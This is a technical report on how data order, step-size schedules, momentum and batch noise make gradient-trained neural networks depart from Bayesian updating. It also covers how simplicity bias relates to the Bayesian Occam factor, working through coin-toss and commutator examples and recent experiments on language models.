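# Order Effects and Simplicity Bias in How Gradient-Trained Neural Networks Learn from Evidence

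## What Bayesian updating requires and what gradient training does instead

Artificial neural networks learn from examples through many small corrections to their parameters. Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change probabilities, starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises all of them by one fixed rule. As a result of that rule, a Bayesian reasoner reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in, and gives simpler hypotheses a calculable advantage. These two properties make Bayesian inference a useful standard for assessing neural networks, whose usual training method guarantees neither.

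An *order effect* occurs when a learner reaches different conclusions from the same evidence only because the evidence came in a different order. It is a *primacy effect* if early evidence counts for more than it should, and a *recency effect* if late evidence does. *Simplicity bias* is a learner's tendency to end at, or first pass through, the functions with short descriptions among those that fit the data.

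### Training by gradient steps

A neural network, ignoring its wiring, is a function f(x; θ). The input x might be the pixels of an image or the words of a text, and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Roberts and Yaida start from this description in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) and note that the largest networks at the time had more than 100 billion weights. Training begins with random values for all the weights. A *loss* then measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in the training data, for instance by adding up the squared differences.

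Each weight has a slope, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The list of all the slopes is the gradient, and a *gradient step* moves every weight a little way downhill:

new θ = old θ − η × gradient of the loss

Here η is the learning rate. If it is small enough, the step lowers the loss on the examples used to compute the gradient, unless the gradient is already zero. The loss on other examples is not guaranteed to fall. Large networks can fit the same training data with many different weight settings, and these may give different predictions on every new case, so how the network generalizes depends heavily on which setting training reaches.

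When each gradient is computed from the whole training set, the order of the examples doesn't matter, because the gradient is a sum over them. But the full sum takes a lot of computation for a large data set, so the usual method is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. The program normally shuffles the examples into new batches before each *epoch*, or complete pass through the data. Order matters in SGD because each batch acts on weights that the previous batch has already changed. Swapping two consecutive batches generally gives a slightly different result, and the leading term of that difference is the *commutator* of the two steps. Order and the random initial weights are two sources of *path dependence*, the sensitivity of the final model to details of its training.

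### Why order cannot matter to a Bayesian

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability before the data. P(D | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability that H gave to the data that in fact occurred. The result is the *posterior*, and P(D) only makes the posteriors add up to one. Suppose the data consist of several observations d₁, d₂, …, dₙ that are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. Then the posterior is proportional to

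P(H) × P(d₁ | H) × P(d₂ | H) × … × P(dₙ | H)

and a product is the same in any order.

If a coin lands heads in six of ten tosses, we can compare the hypothesis that it is fair with the hypothesis that its chance of heads, p, is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally probable beforehand (a uniform prior). Under the first hypothesis, any particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1/1024. Under the second, a particular sequence with six heads has a probability of 1/2310, which is the average of p⁶(1 − p)⁴ over all values of p.

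Updating after each toss gives the same result. Under the uniform prior, after h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the six heads come first, their probability is 1/7 and that of the four tails that follow is 1/330. If the four tails come first, their probability is 1/5 and that of the six heads is 1/462. Either way, the product is 1/2310. Six heads in a row favour the unknown-bias hypothesis by a factor of about 9, and four tails in a row by about 3. The reasoner's beliefs therefore differ partway through, but they are the same after all ten tosses.

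A minimal gradient learner for these tosses has one weight q, its estimate of the chance of heads, which starts at 0.5. With a squared-error loss and a suitable learning rate, each toss moves q a tenth of the way towards 1 (for heads) or 0 (for tails). Six heads followed by four tails leave q at 0.48, while four tails followed by six heads leave it at 0.64. The Bayesian estimate, the posterior mean, is 7/12, or about 0.58, in either order. The gradient learner shows a recency effect because every toss moves q by the same fraction of the remaining distance. If successive tosses instead moved q by a third, a quarter, a fifth of the distance and so on, it would reproduce the Bayesian estimate exactly. Nobody has an equally simple fix for a network with billions of interacting weights.

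Training also differs from Bayesian updating in other ways. A Bayesian counts each toss once, because counting the same ten tosses again would treat them as twenty, whereas SGD commonly goes through its data for many epochs. A Bayesian also keeps every hypothesis, weighted by its posterior, while a trained network has a single setting of the weights. The two methods are still related. Many common losses are the negative logarithm of a likelihood, so lowering the loss raises the likelihood, and a penalty on large weights has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. But as Roberts and Yaida point out, a wide network has a continuum of best-fitting settings, and which one training finds depends on the initial weights, the algorithm and its learning rate.

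Exact Bayesian inference would require integrating over all the weights, which is infeasible for large networks. Approximations can give results that depend on the order of the data, and Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, proposes learning from data that arrive in sequence as one test of an approximation's quality. People also depart from the Bayesian ideal.

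The theorem covers the order in which a reasoner learns the facts, but the order of events can itself be a fact. If the coin might be wearing down, six heads followed by four tails is different evidence from four tails followed by six heads, and a Bayesian may draw different conclusions from each. In this report, "order effect" refers only to cases where the order of the evidence carries no information about the question.

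### The Bayesian Occam factor

The coin example also shows a preference for simplicity, even though none was built in. With six heads, the fair coin is favored by a factor of 2310/1024, or about 2.3, even though some biased coins fit the tosses better. The unknown-bias hypothesis gives more probability to outcomes such as ten heads or none, which leaves less for the one that occurred. With nine heads, the fair coin still gives the sequence a probability of 1/1024, but the unknown bias gives it 1/110, so the more flexible hypothesis is favored by a factor of about 9. Reordering the tosses does not change these figures.

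The *evidence* for a hypothesis with adjustable parameters is the probability it gives to the data. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, writes this as the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values multiplied by a penalty, the *Bayesian Occam factor*, named after Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer the simplest adequate explanation. The factor is roughly the share of the hypothesis's original range of parameter values that remains plausible after the data. For six heads, the best-fitting bias is 0.6, which makes the sequence 1.2 times as probable as a fair coin does. The Occam factor is about 0.36, so the flexible hypothesis has less evidence than the fair coin. For nine heads, the best fit makes the sequence about 40 times as probable as a fair coin does, so the flexible hypothesis has more evidence even after multiplying by an Occam factor of 0.23.

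The penalty can be very large. In an example from MacKay, both the rule "add 4" and a cubic formula with fractional coefficients produce the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. When he gives the two types of rule equal prior probability and plausible ranges for their parameters, the arithmetic progression is about forty million times more probable.

*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) recounts that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys built a preference for simple laws into the prior by hand in 1921, and that others showed only around 1980 that Bayes' rule supplies one by itself. The strength of this preference depends on the prior over the parameters, so it is definite only once someone has fixed the priors. If the rival to the fair coin confines the bias to between 0.4 and 0.6, its evidence for six heads rises to about 1/1066 and the fair coin's advantage almost disappears. Fowlie makes the same point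 with four measurements of a falling object's position. They favour a quadratic law over a cubic one by a factor of about 120 when the cubic term could have been large, but hardly at all when background knowledge had already confined it to tiny values.

The Bayesian preference for the simpler hypothesis also fades as data accumulate. With 60 heads in 100 tosses, the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias are almost equally well supported, but with 600 heads in 1,000, the coin of unknown bias is favored by a factor of about twenty million.

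### Description length and its stand-ins

An ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for an outcome of probability P, so the better hypothesis is the one under which the message is shorter. The sequence with six heads takes 10 bits under the fair coin and 11.2 under the unknown bias. The sequence with nine heads takes 10 and 6.8 bits, respectively.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to networks by splitting the message into two parts: the bits that specify a model, and the bits that specify the correct answers to someone who already has the model. The first part has a fixed length for a given model, while the second grows with the number of examples. A learner that minimised the total length would use a crude model when data are few and switch to a more elaborate one when it saved more bits on the answers than it added to the model's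 description, much as the verdict on the coin shifts between 100 tosses and 1,000.

The *description length* of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to specify it. The shortest possible description length is the hypothesis's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can produce a string of 128 alternating zeros and ones, but for most strings of that length, no program is much shorter than the string itself. No procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so experimenters measure something else instead.

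Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no, so each function can be written as a list of 128 answers. They measured a function's complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by exploiting repeated patterns. They also tried measuring it by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and by how readily the output changes when an input does. The measures broadly agreed but differed in which regularities they detected. Marty and colleagues use *prequential coding*, which encodes each example using the predictions of a model fitted to the examples before it. The toss-by-toss calculation of 1/2310 is a small example of this method.

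Other researchers measure simplicity by counting the straight pieces in a classifier's decision boundary, or by how rapidly a function oscillates. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that the literature contains several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent. A finding that networks prefer simple functions therefore applies to a particular measure of simplicity and may not hold for another.

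### Three claims under one name

"Simplicity bias" is also ambiguous because the term covers three distinct claims about the stage at which a network's preference for simple functions arises. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) attributes this preference to parameterizations, initialization and training together. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) separates explanations based on the network's design, whatever the training method, from those based on the course of learning.

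**Random weights favor simple functions.** Before training, a network's *prior over functions* is the probability that randomly drawn weights make it compute a given function. For the 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven inputs, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that these probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, and all the highly probable functions had low complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, added up the probability at each level of complexity and found that the total was nearly the same at every level for a network with a standard spread of initial weights. Any one simple function is vastly more probable than any one complex function, but there are so many more complex ones that the two effects roughly cancel. It is therefore too strong to say that most random weights give simple functions. The bias is still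 strong, because a function picked uniformly at random would almost certainly be complex.

**Networks learn simple functions first.** Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found that a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, accounts for almost all of a network's improvement in the first epochs. The network learns more complex functions later and retains what the linear classifier got right.

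**Trained networks can ignore complex features when a simple one suffices.** In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone works well except on polar bears, while shape requires a more complicated rule but works almost perfectly. On artificial data sets whose features varied in complexity, they found that networks could rely entirely on the simplest feature, even when the others were more predictive.

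None of these claims entails another. A network that starts with simple functions may go on to learn complex ones, as Nakkiran and colleagues observed, or it may stop at the first one that works. A bias in the random initial weights may also not survive training. Das and colleagues trained an image classifier from initial weights of different overall size. With SGD at a low learning rate, accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on that size, although every version fitted its training data almost perfectly. A well-tuned training recipe removed the difference. The experiment shows that training can preserve or erase the effects of the initial weights, but it doesn't show what happens to a simplicity bias, because it varied the scale of the weights rather than the simplicity of the functions.

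The claim about random weights is the closest to Bayesian updating. If training picked among the functions that fit the data in proportion to their prior probability, it would be sampling from a Bayesian posterior. The claims about early learning and ignored features have no direct counterpart in Bayes' rule.

### Three kinds of updating

Networks also take in evidence in more than one way, and an order effect in one need not appear in another.

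Within a single training run, the program updates the weights by gradient steps and reshuffles the same examples each epoch. An example that comes late in one epoch may come early in the next, so order effects have some chance of averaging out.

Many networks are trained in successive stages, each with its own data. A language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, typically trains first on a large, varied collection of text and then on smaller sets that teach it to follow instructions or handle a particular subject. Every stage changes the weights by gradient steps, but the early material may never appear again. The typical risk is *forgetting*, the loss of performance on earlier material caused by training on later material. A Bayesian would use the posterior from each stage as the prior for the next and so lose no information from the earlier data.

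*In-context updating* does not change the network's weights. Someone puts a record of ten tosses into the prompt (the input text) of a trained language model and asks for the chance of heads on the next toss. The answer may shift with each added toss, and one can compare the answer after all ten with the Bayesian figure of 7/12. Since no gradient steps occur, any order effect in the answer comes from how the fixed network processes the positions of items in the text.

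## Theory: why the order of gradient steps changes the result

The one-weight coin learner showed a recency effect that shrinking steps would have removed. A smaller example shows why, and a similar calculation works for a network with any number of weights.

### Estimating an average

A learner has to estimate the average of some numbers that arrive one at a time. Its single weight q starts at 0, and its loss on a number d is ½(q − d)². The gradient of this loss is q − d, so a gradient step of size η gives

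new q = q + η(d − q)

With η fixed at 0.5, each step moves q halfway towards the current number. The data 1, 1, 0, 0 take q to 0.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.1875. The data 0, 0, 1, 1 leave q at 0 for two steps and then take it to 0.5 and 0.75. Both sequences average 0.5, but each final estimate is closer to the later numbers, so this learner shows a strong recency effect. The last number has a weight of 1/2 in the final estimate, the one before it 1/4, and the first 1/16.

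Now let the step size be 1/t for the t-th number. The data 1, 1, 0, 0 take q to 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the data 0, 0, 1, 1 take it to 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2. After each number, q equals the average of the numbers so far, so their order cannot affect the final estimate. Only the step-size schedule has changed from before, so for this learner the schedule alone determines whether order matters.

The 1/t schedule gives every number equal weight because two opposite effects cancel. Of two neighbouring numbers, the earlier gets a step of 1/t and the later a step of 1/(t + 1), so the earlier starts with an advantage of 1/(t(t + 1)). The later step then shrinks the earlier number's contribution by 1/t × 1/(t + 1), which is the same amount. With a fixed step size, the earlier contribution still shrinks but has no initial advantage to offset this, so later numbers get more weight, which is a recency effect.

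This cancellation requires every loss to have the same known curvature. For models that are linear in many weights, statisticians use recursive least squares, which replaces the step size with a matrix that changes after every example. This method is exact because squared-error loss is quadratic in the weights of a linear model. A neural network's loss generally isn't quadratic in its weights, and for a network with n weights the matrix would need n² entries.

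### Two steps in either order

Two batches, A and B, have losses L_A and L_B, with gradients g_A and g_B at the starting weights θ. The calculation also uses the *Hessian* of each loss, H_A and H_B, which describes the loss's curvature. A Hessian is a table with a row and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. Multiplying the Hessian by a small movement of the weights closely approximates the resulting change in the gradient.

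A step on A moves the weights to θ − ηg_A. At this new point, the gradient of L_B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. The second step uses this changed gradient, so the two orders end at

A then B: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A + terms of order η³

B then A: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B + terms of order η³

The parts proportional to η are identical. Subtracting leaves

(A then B) − (B then A) = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + terms of order η³

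The η² term is the commutator of the two steps. The vector in parentheses is the *Lie bracket* of the two gradient fields, or the bracket for short. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that the remainder is at most a constant times η³ if the Hessians vary smoothly near the starting weights.

To check the formula on a single weight θ, let L_A = ½(θ − 1)² and L_B = ½(θ + 1)², and start at θ = 0 with η = 0.1. The initial gradients are g_A = −1 and g_B = +1, and both Hessians equal 1. A step on A moves θ to 0.1, where the gradient of L_B is 1.1, so the step on B ends at 0.1 − 0.11 = −0.01. The reverse order ends at +0.01. The first result minus the second is −0.02, which matches the formula's 0.01 × (−1 − 1). There is no remainder because the curvature is constant.

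To leading order, the difference in any loss L_E between the two orders is η² times the inner product of the gradient of L_E with the bracket. For L_A, this is 0.01 × (−1) × (−2) = 0.02. The computed losses differ by this amount. L_A is 0.51005 after A then B and 0.49005 after B then A, so it is lower when A comes last.

The bracket is zero when, for instance, the two batches affect separate weights that don't interact in either loss. Dherin (2023) argues in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis* that the bracket is likely to be small for two batches of the same task, whose gradients tend to agree, and large when the data change abruptly.

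A smaller learning rate shrinks the commutator of two single steps, but order still matters when each data set gets a long block of training. With k steps on A and then k on B, reversing the order swaps k² pairs of steps, so the difference in the result grows roughly as (kη)², where η is the learning rate. Halving η and doubling k leaves it unchanged. Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, derive the corresponding result for infinitely small steps, where the difference is proportional to the product of the training times on A and B.

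### When order washes out

The order of gradient steps doesn't affect the final solution if the combined loss is convex (bowl-shaped) with a single minimum and training converges to it. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, contrasts the convex case with a network's non-convex loss, where order can affect where training ends.

Many passes through the data do not remove the effect of order unless the learner converges. If the averaging learner repeats 1, 1, 0, 0 forever with a step of 0.5, its estimate at the end of each pass settles at 0.2. If it repeats 0, 0, 1, 1, the estimate settles at 0.8. With a step of 0.01, the estimates settle at 0.495 and 0.505. Both reach 0.5 only if the steps shrink towards zero, slowly enough for the learner to get there. Even then, order affects how long training takes. *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations*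 (2025) derives a measure of the error that a given order introduces, and a smaller error means faster convergence.

When a loss has several minima, a tiny difference in the starting parameters can change which one training reaches. Suppose that after one step each on A and B, the learner trains on a third loss, L_C = ¼(θ² − 1)², which has a peak at 0 and minima at −1 and +1. Training on A then B left θ at −0.01, so further steps take it to −1, while B then A left it at +0.01, so they take it to +1. Within a hundred steps of size 0.1, the gap grows from 0.02 to 2. Both solutions fit C perfectly, and nothing in the later training would show that the order of the two earlier batches determined which one the learner reached.

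Having many solutions isn't enough to make the order of steps matter. A linear model with more weights than examples can fit its data in infinitely many ways, but if training starts from zero weights and converges to a perfect fit, gradient steps on the squared error reach the same solution in any order. Each step adds a multiple of one example's input to the weights, and only one perfect fit is a sum of such multiples. Networks with several layers have no such guarantee, because the directions in which each example can move the weights change as the weights change.

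### The average effect of shuffling

Training programs normally shuffle their batches, so the average effect of order matters. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the two-step calculation to an epoch of m batches. To first order in η, the epoch has the same effect as one large step on the whole data set, whatever the order. The second-order part contains a term H_j g_k for every pair in which batch k comes before batch j. Since k comes first in half of all orders, averaging gives half of H_j g_k and half of H_k g_j for each pair, and the brackets cancel.

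Something remains after the cancellation. With a small but finite learning rate, the average endpoint lies close to the path of steepest descent on a modified loss:

average batch loss + (η/4) × average squared length of the batch gradients

The second part is an *implicit penalty*, meaning it isn't written into the loss. It favours regions where every batch has a small gradient, so the loss is flat and the batch gradients are similar. When Smith and colleagues added the penalty to the loss explicitly and trained at a low learning rate, accuracy on new images improved. The penalty is zero at any weights that fit every example perfectly, because every batch gradient is zero there. It can therefore influence which perfect fit the network approaches, but it does not pull the network away from fitting the data.

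Each fixed order deviates from this average by η²/2 times the sum of the brackets over all pairs of batches, with the earlier batch as A. In the one-weight example, the average endpoint is 0 and the two orders end at −0.01 and +0.01. Reversing an order flips the sign of every bracket, so following an epoch with the same batches in reverse cancels the deviation at order η², as Smith and colleagues point out.

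This correction is equivalent to an order-specific penalty only in special cases. Dherin shows that two successive steps follow a modified loss with a flatness penalty for each batch, plus a separate term proportional to the bracket. That term is the gradient of a further penalty only if the two Hessians commute (H_A H_B = H_B H_A), which they always do when the network has a single weight but rarely do when it has many. Training in a fixed order can therefore move the weights in ways that gradient descent on a modified loss could not.

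How these corrections add up depends on whether the program reshuffles the examples between epochs. LeDoux compares random shuffles to a random walk, because the deviations partly cancel and their sum grows only as the square root of the number of steps. Under a consistent order, the sum can grow in proportion to the number of steps. If nothing damped the deviations, a hundred epochs would produce about ten times the deviation of one epoch with reshuffling, and a hundred times with the same order throughout. LeDoux also reports that a network learned a modular-arithmetic task under two fixed orders but not with reshuffling.

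The calculation by Smith and colleagues assumes that η times the number of batches is small, which they call "an extreme approximation". *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) relaxes part of this assumption by allowing strong curvature, though the weights must still move only a short distance in an epoch. Along steeply curved directions, shuffled SGD then behaves on average like SGD that draws every batch independently. Along flat directions, it also drifts towards weights where gradients vary less between examples. If two perfect fits lie in the same connected flat region, shuffling favours the flatter one.

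This is a preference among solutions that fit the data, and the loss function does not contain it. But it is a simplicity bias only to the extent that flat solutions also have short descriptions, and neither calculation establishes that they do. Flatness describes the loss near a particular setting of the weights, while description length is a property of the function the network computes.

### Forecasting the better order in language models

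A program can compute the commutator without training in either order, so the commutator can serve as a forecast of which order is better. Sweeney takes two data sets, A and B, and a target E on which the model should perform well. If the inner product of E's gradient with the commutator is negative, the forecast is that A should come first. The computation needs three gradients and two Hessian-vector products, which don't require writing out the full Hessian. Sweeney improves the estimate by evaluating E's gradient near where both orders end up.

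In the main tests, Sweeney fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Some experiments used instructions of different types. Others used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better-rated one. With one step on each data set, the forecast was right about which order was better in 471 of 480 cases for instructions (98.1%) and 352 of 356 for preferences (98.9%), compared with 50% for guessing. With 20 steps on each data set and a forecast still computed only at the start, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%.

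Accuracy declines gradually as the number of steps grows. On Llama-3.2-1B, a model of similar size, with ordinary text from different sources, it was 93.0% after one step per data set, 89.4% after 10, 81.5% after 20 and 65.3% after 50. Curvature adds information at short range. In the one-step tests on ordinary text, the forecast was right in 82% to 92% of cases across four language models, compared with 61% to 78% for a simpler forecast based on the angles between gradients.

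Most of these experiments trained only two weight matrices in the model's last layer, about 1–2% of all the weights, and computed the forecast for those same matrices. When Sweeney trained the corresponding matrices in the last eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 80.9%. The near-perfect one-step results mainly confirm that the η² formula works at usable step sizes. The 20-step and 50-step results are more informative about real training, where a single stage can run for thousands of steps and usually changes many more weights.

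In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) studied the commutator over longer runs in small image classifiers. For a single pair of steps, the measured difference between the two orders was 0.99 to 1.00 times the predicted difference at learning rates up to 0.01. Kwapong then trained networks on two tasks in both orders, for several hundred steps per task, and measured the size of the commutator during the first 20 steps of the second task. When the networks had learned the first task well, this early measurement predicted how the runs ranked by eventual order effect, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.83. With a network that had only half learned the first task, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.29. In these experiments, the order effect on the first task was almost identical to the amount of forgetting.

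### Pre-registered tests of the commutator

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, set out their predictions and the criteria for passing before running their main tests on nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion weights. They used *LoRA*, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They measured order sensitivity as the distance between the final weights from the two orders, divided by the distance that the weights moved during training. According to the commutator formula, this ratio is proportional to the learning rate, and they defined the onset of order sensitivity as the learning rate at which the ratio reaches 10%.

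| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The commutator gives the onset of order sensitivity, using the same batches for both calculations | Held on all seven models with reliable curvature estimates |
| The commutator lies along the most curved directions far more than chance would allow | Held on the same seven models |
| The onset formula also works when all weights are trainable | Held for the median onset; a check at other learning rates failed |
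| A commutator from one sample of data forecasts order effects on other samples | Not supported |
| The gradient predicts how the loss changes along its own direction | Held for the median of every model |
| The gradient predicts which random weight changes help | Held for the median of every model |
| Curvature is much greater along the gradient than in a random direction | Held in size on seven models, but not always in sign |
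| Gradients stay within a stable low-dimensional space | Stability failed within 16–80 steps; the original test of dimension could not fail |
| The effects of two tasks' weight changes on internal activity add up | Failed on two of three held-out models |
| A gradient step shifts internal activity in the direction that separates a task's labels | Failed for the median of every model |

Measured and predicted differences agreed closely on shared batches, with a median ratio of 1.002. The learning rate at which order began to matter ranged from 0.000017 to 0.05, depending on the model and the pair of tasks. In 15 of 41 cases, order began to matter while the weights had moved little enough for the gradient alone to predict the effect of a single update. So a step can be predictable by itself and still interact strongly with the next one. The bracket was also larger relative to the gradients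 when all the weights were trainable, typically by a factor of 4 and in one case by 60, so Sweeney's results from a small subset of weights may not extend to whole networks.

The failed forecast is the most important result for practical use. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko estimated the bracket on one sample, trained in both orders on a second and measured the effects on a third. Only 47 of 120 cases stayed within the learning rates they had specified in advance, which made the overall test invalid by their own rules. In the valid cases, the predicted and actual differences between the endpoints had a median cosine similarity of 0.043, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The pass mark was 0.50. When the bracket and the updates used the same sample, the similarity was 0.9987.

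These findings don't directly contradict Sweeney's. Sweeney scored only which order was better, while this test also required the forecast to get the direction and size of the effect right, and it used different models, tasks and trainable weights. Forecasts did slightly better with the bracket for the correct pair of tasks than with one for a mismatched pair, so the bracket carried a little information about the specific pair. But the commutator depends heavily on which examples are in the batches. It is well established as an explanation of why swapping two given steps changes the result, but much less so as a way to plan the order of data that a program has not yet drawn.

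### Traces in the weights

If the order of two steps changes the weights in a predictable direction, it should be possible to infer the order from the weights. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) tested this by taking a step on each of two data sets, in both orders, and comparing the two resulting models. Projecting the difference between their weights onto the bracket identified which model came from which order in 92% of cases across four language models, compared with 50% by chance. The method needs both models and both candidate data sets, so it can't recover the training history of a single unfamiliar model.

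The trace also affects particular outputs. Sweeney converted the bracket into a score for each *token*, the word or word fragment that a language model predicts. On three models, the 20 highest-scoring tokens overlapped by 82–99% with those from the measured weight difference or from a bracket computed on separate batches. For random directions of the same length, the overlap was 35–49%. In Qwen-3-4B, reducing the influence of the ten tokens with the largest predicted contributions closed a median of 32% of the loss gap between the orders. Doing the same to equally frequent tokens with scores near zero had almost no effect. The trace faded as training continued.

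### Momentum and Adam

Everything so far assumes plain SGD, in which each step depends only on the current weights and the current batch. Most language models are trained with *Adam* or its variant AdamW, which set each step using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. These averages are part of the *optimizer state*, and they change how order effects depend on the learning rate.

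With *momentum*, which keeps only a running average of gradients, the order of the batches matters even without curvature. Suppose each step moves the weights by η times an average made of 90% the old average and 10% the new gradient. Over two steps that start with an average of zero, the first gradient contributes 0.10 and then 0.09, for a total of 0.19, while the second contributes only 0.10. Swapping the batches therefore changes the result in proportion to η, instead of η² as in plain SGD. In the example with L_A and L_B, A then B ends at +0.0089 and B then A ends at −0.0089. These signs are the reverse of plain SGD's because the first batch now has the greater influence.

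Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, proved the general version and tested it on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. The order effect grew as the learning rate to the power 0.998 with momentum and 1.988 with plain SGD, so halving the learning rate roughly halves the effect with momentum and quarters it with plain SGD. AdamW also had an exponent close to 1. When Sweeney lengthened the optimizer's memory in step with the reduction in learning rate, the exponent returned to about 2.

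This first-order effect applies to a short window of training. If two runs with momentum see A and B in opposite orders and then train on identical batches, momentum's running average keeps applying what remains of the second gradient, and the first-order gap shrinks by about a tenth with each step. Independent reshuffling also lets the effects of different windows partly cancel. Forecasts based on plain SGD are much less accurate under AdamW. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney found that the unmodified forecast picked the better order in 57.1% of cases after 20 AdamW steps per data set, against 81.5% with SGD. An exploratory version that included Adam's state reached 59.6% after 10 steps.

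Order effects of this kind are small in absolute terms, but they can reverse a close comparison. In the study of optimizer memory, Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 AdamW steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 different shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate, the mixtures' average losses differed by 0.0013, while the standard deviation across shuffles was 0.0042. Testing each mixture with a single shuffle would have favored the mixture with the higher average loss about 44% of the time.

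## Theory: when gradient training would sample from a Bayesian posterior

Random batches make the outcome of training partly random. Several theorists have argued that this randomness can make SGD approximately Bayesian. If the randomness has the right form and training lasts long enough, the final weights are a random draw from a posterior distribution over weights.

### Sampling by noisy descent

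Let C(θ) be the loss summed over all the training data, plus any penalty on large weights. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior, the posterior probability of a weight setting is proportional to exp(−C). Plain gradient descent moves to a setting where C is low and stops there. To draw settings in proportion to their posterior probability, a program can add noise to every movement, following the *Langevin equation*, which physicists use for a particle jostled by the molecules of a fluid:

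dθ = −∇C(θ) dt + √(2T) dW

In each short time dt, the weights move downhill along the gradient ∇C, and each weight also receives an independent random kick dW with variance dt. The *temperature* T sets the size of the kicks. Over time, the probability of finding the weights at θ approaches a *resting distribution*:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−C(θ)/T)

At T = 1, this is the posterior. At any other temperature it is a *tempered posterior*, which is more concentrated on the lowest losses if T is below 1 and more spread out if T is above 1.

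The time a process spends near a minimum depends on the minimum's width as well as its depth. If two minima are equally deep but one has 100 times the curvature, a process with a single weight spends about ten times as long in the flatter one. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that at T = 1, the probability of being in the basin around a minimum is proportional to the Bayesian evidence for that basin. A process that had reached this resting distribution would therefore apply the Occam factor without anyone computing it.

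### How learning rate and batch size set the temperature

Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011 adding the noise deliberately. Ordinary SGD already has some noise, because the gradient of a small batch differs from the gradient of the whole data set. The error in one step has a variance proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. The number of steps needed to move a given distance downhill is proportional to 1/η, so the total variance over that distance is proportional to η/B. Because the loss C is a sum over N examples, the temperature on the scale of C is proportional to ηN/B.

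Suppose, for example, that the averaging learner from the previous section has a data set of N numbers with a variance of 1 and draws one at random for each step. With a fixed learning rate η, its estimate keeps fluctuating around the average with a variance of about η/2. The Bayesian posterior for the average, with a flat prior, has a variance of 1/N, so the two match if η = 2/N, which is 0.002 for 1,000 numbers. At a learning rate of 0.01, the variance is five times too large, which corresponds to T = 5. Using batches of five brings it back to T = 1.

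Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the general version of this rule. SGD's distribution over weights best matches the posterior when the learning rate is 2B/N divided by the average noise variance per weight. In linear regression, the measured spread of the weights closely matched their prediction. But linear regression has a single minimum, and their theory describes SGD only once it is near a minimum. They note that their assumptions often fail in the earlier "search phase".

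Smith and Le extended the analysis to all of training. In their tests on a small network that classified handwritten digits, the batch size that gave the highest accuracy on new images grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. It also grew in proportion to training set size above about 20,000 images. These results support the idea that ηN/B controls how noise affects training. They are weaker evidence for posterior sampling, since noise could improve accuracy without producing the right probabilities.

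### Assumptions that real networks break

The noise in the Langevin equation is the same in every direction and at every weight setting, while the noise in SGD varies with both. When a model's predicted probabilities are close to correct, the gradient noise is strongest in the directions of greatest curvature. Suppose the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, and one direction has 100 times the curvature of another. The posterior variance is then 100 times smaller in the direction with more curvature, but the formula of Mandt and colleagues gives SGD the same variance in both. No choice of temperature can correct this mismatch. Rescaling each step by the inverse of the noise matrix would correct it, but that matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes it impractical for a large network.

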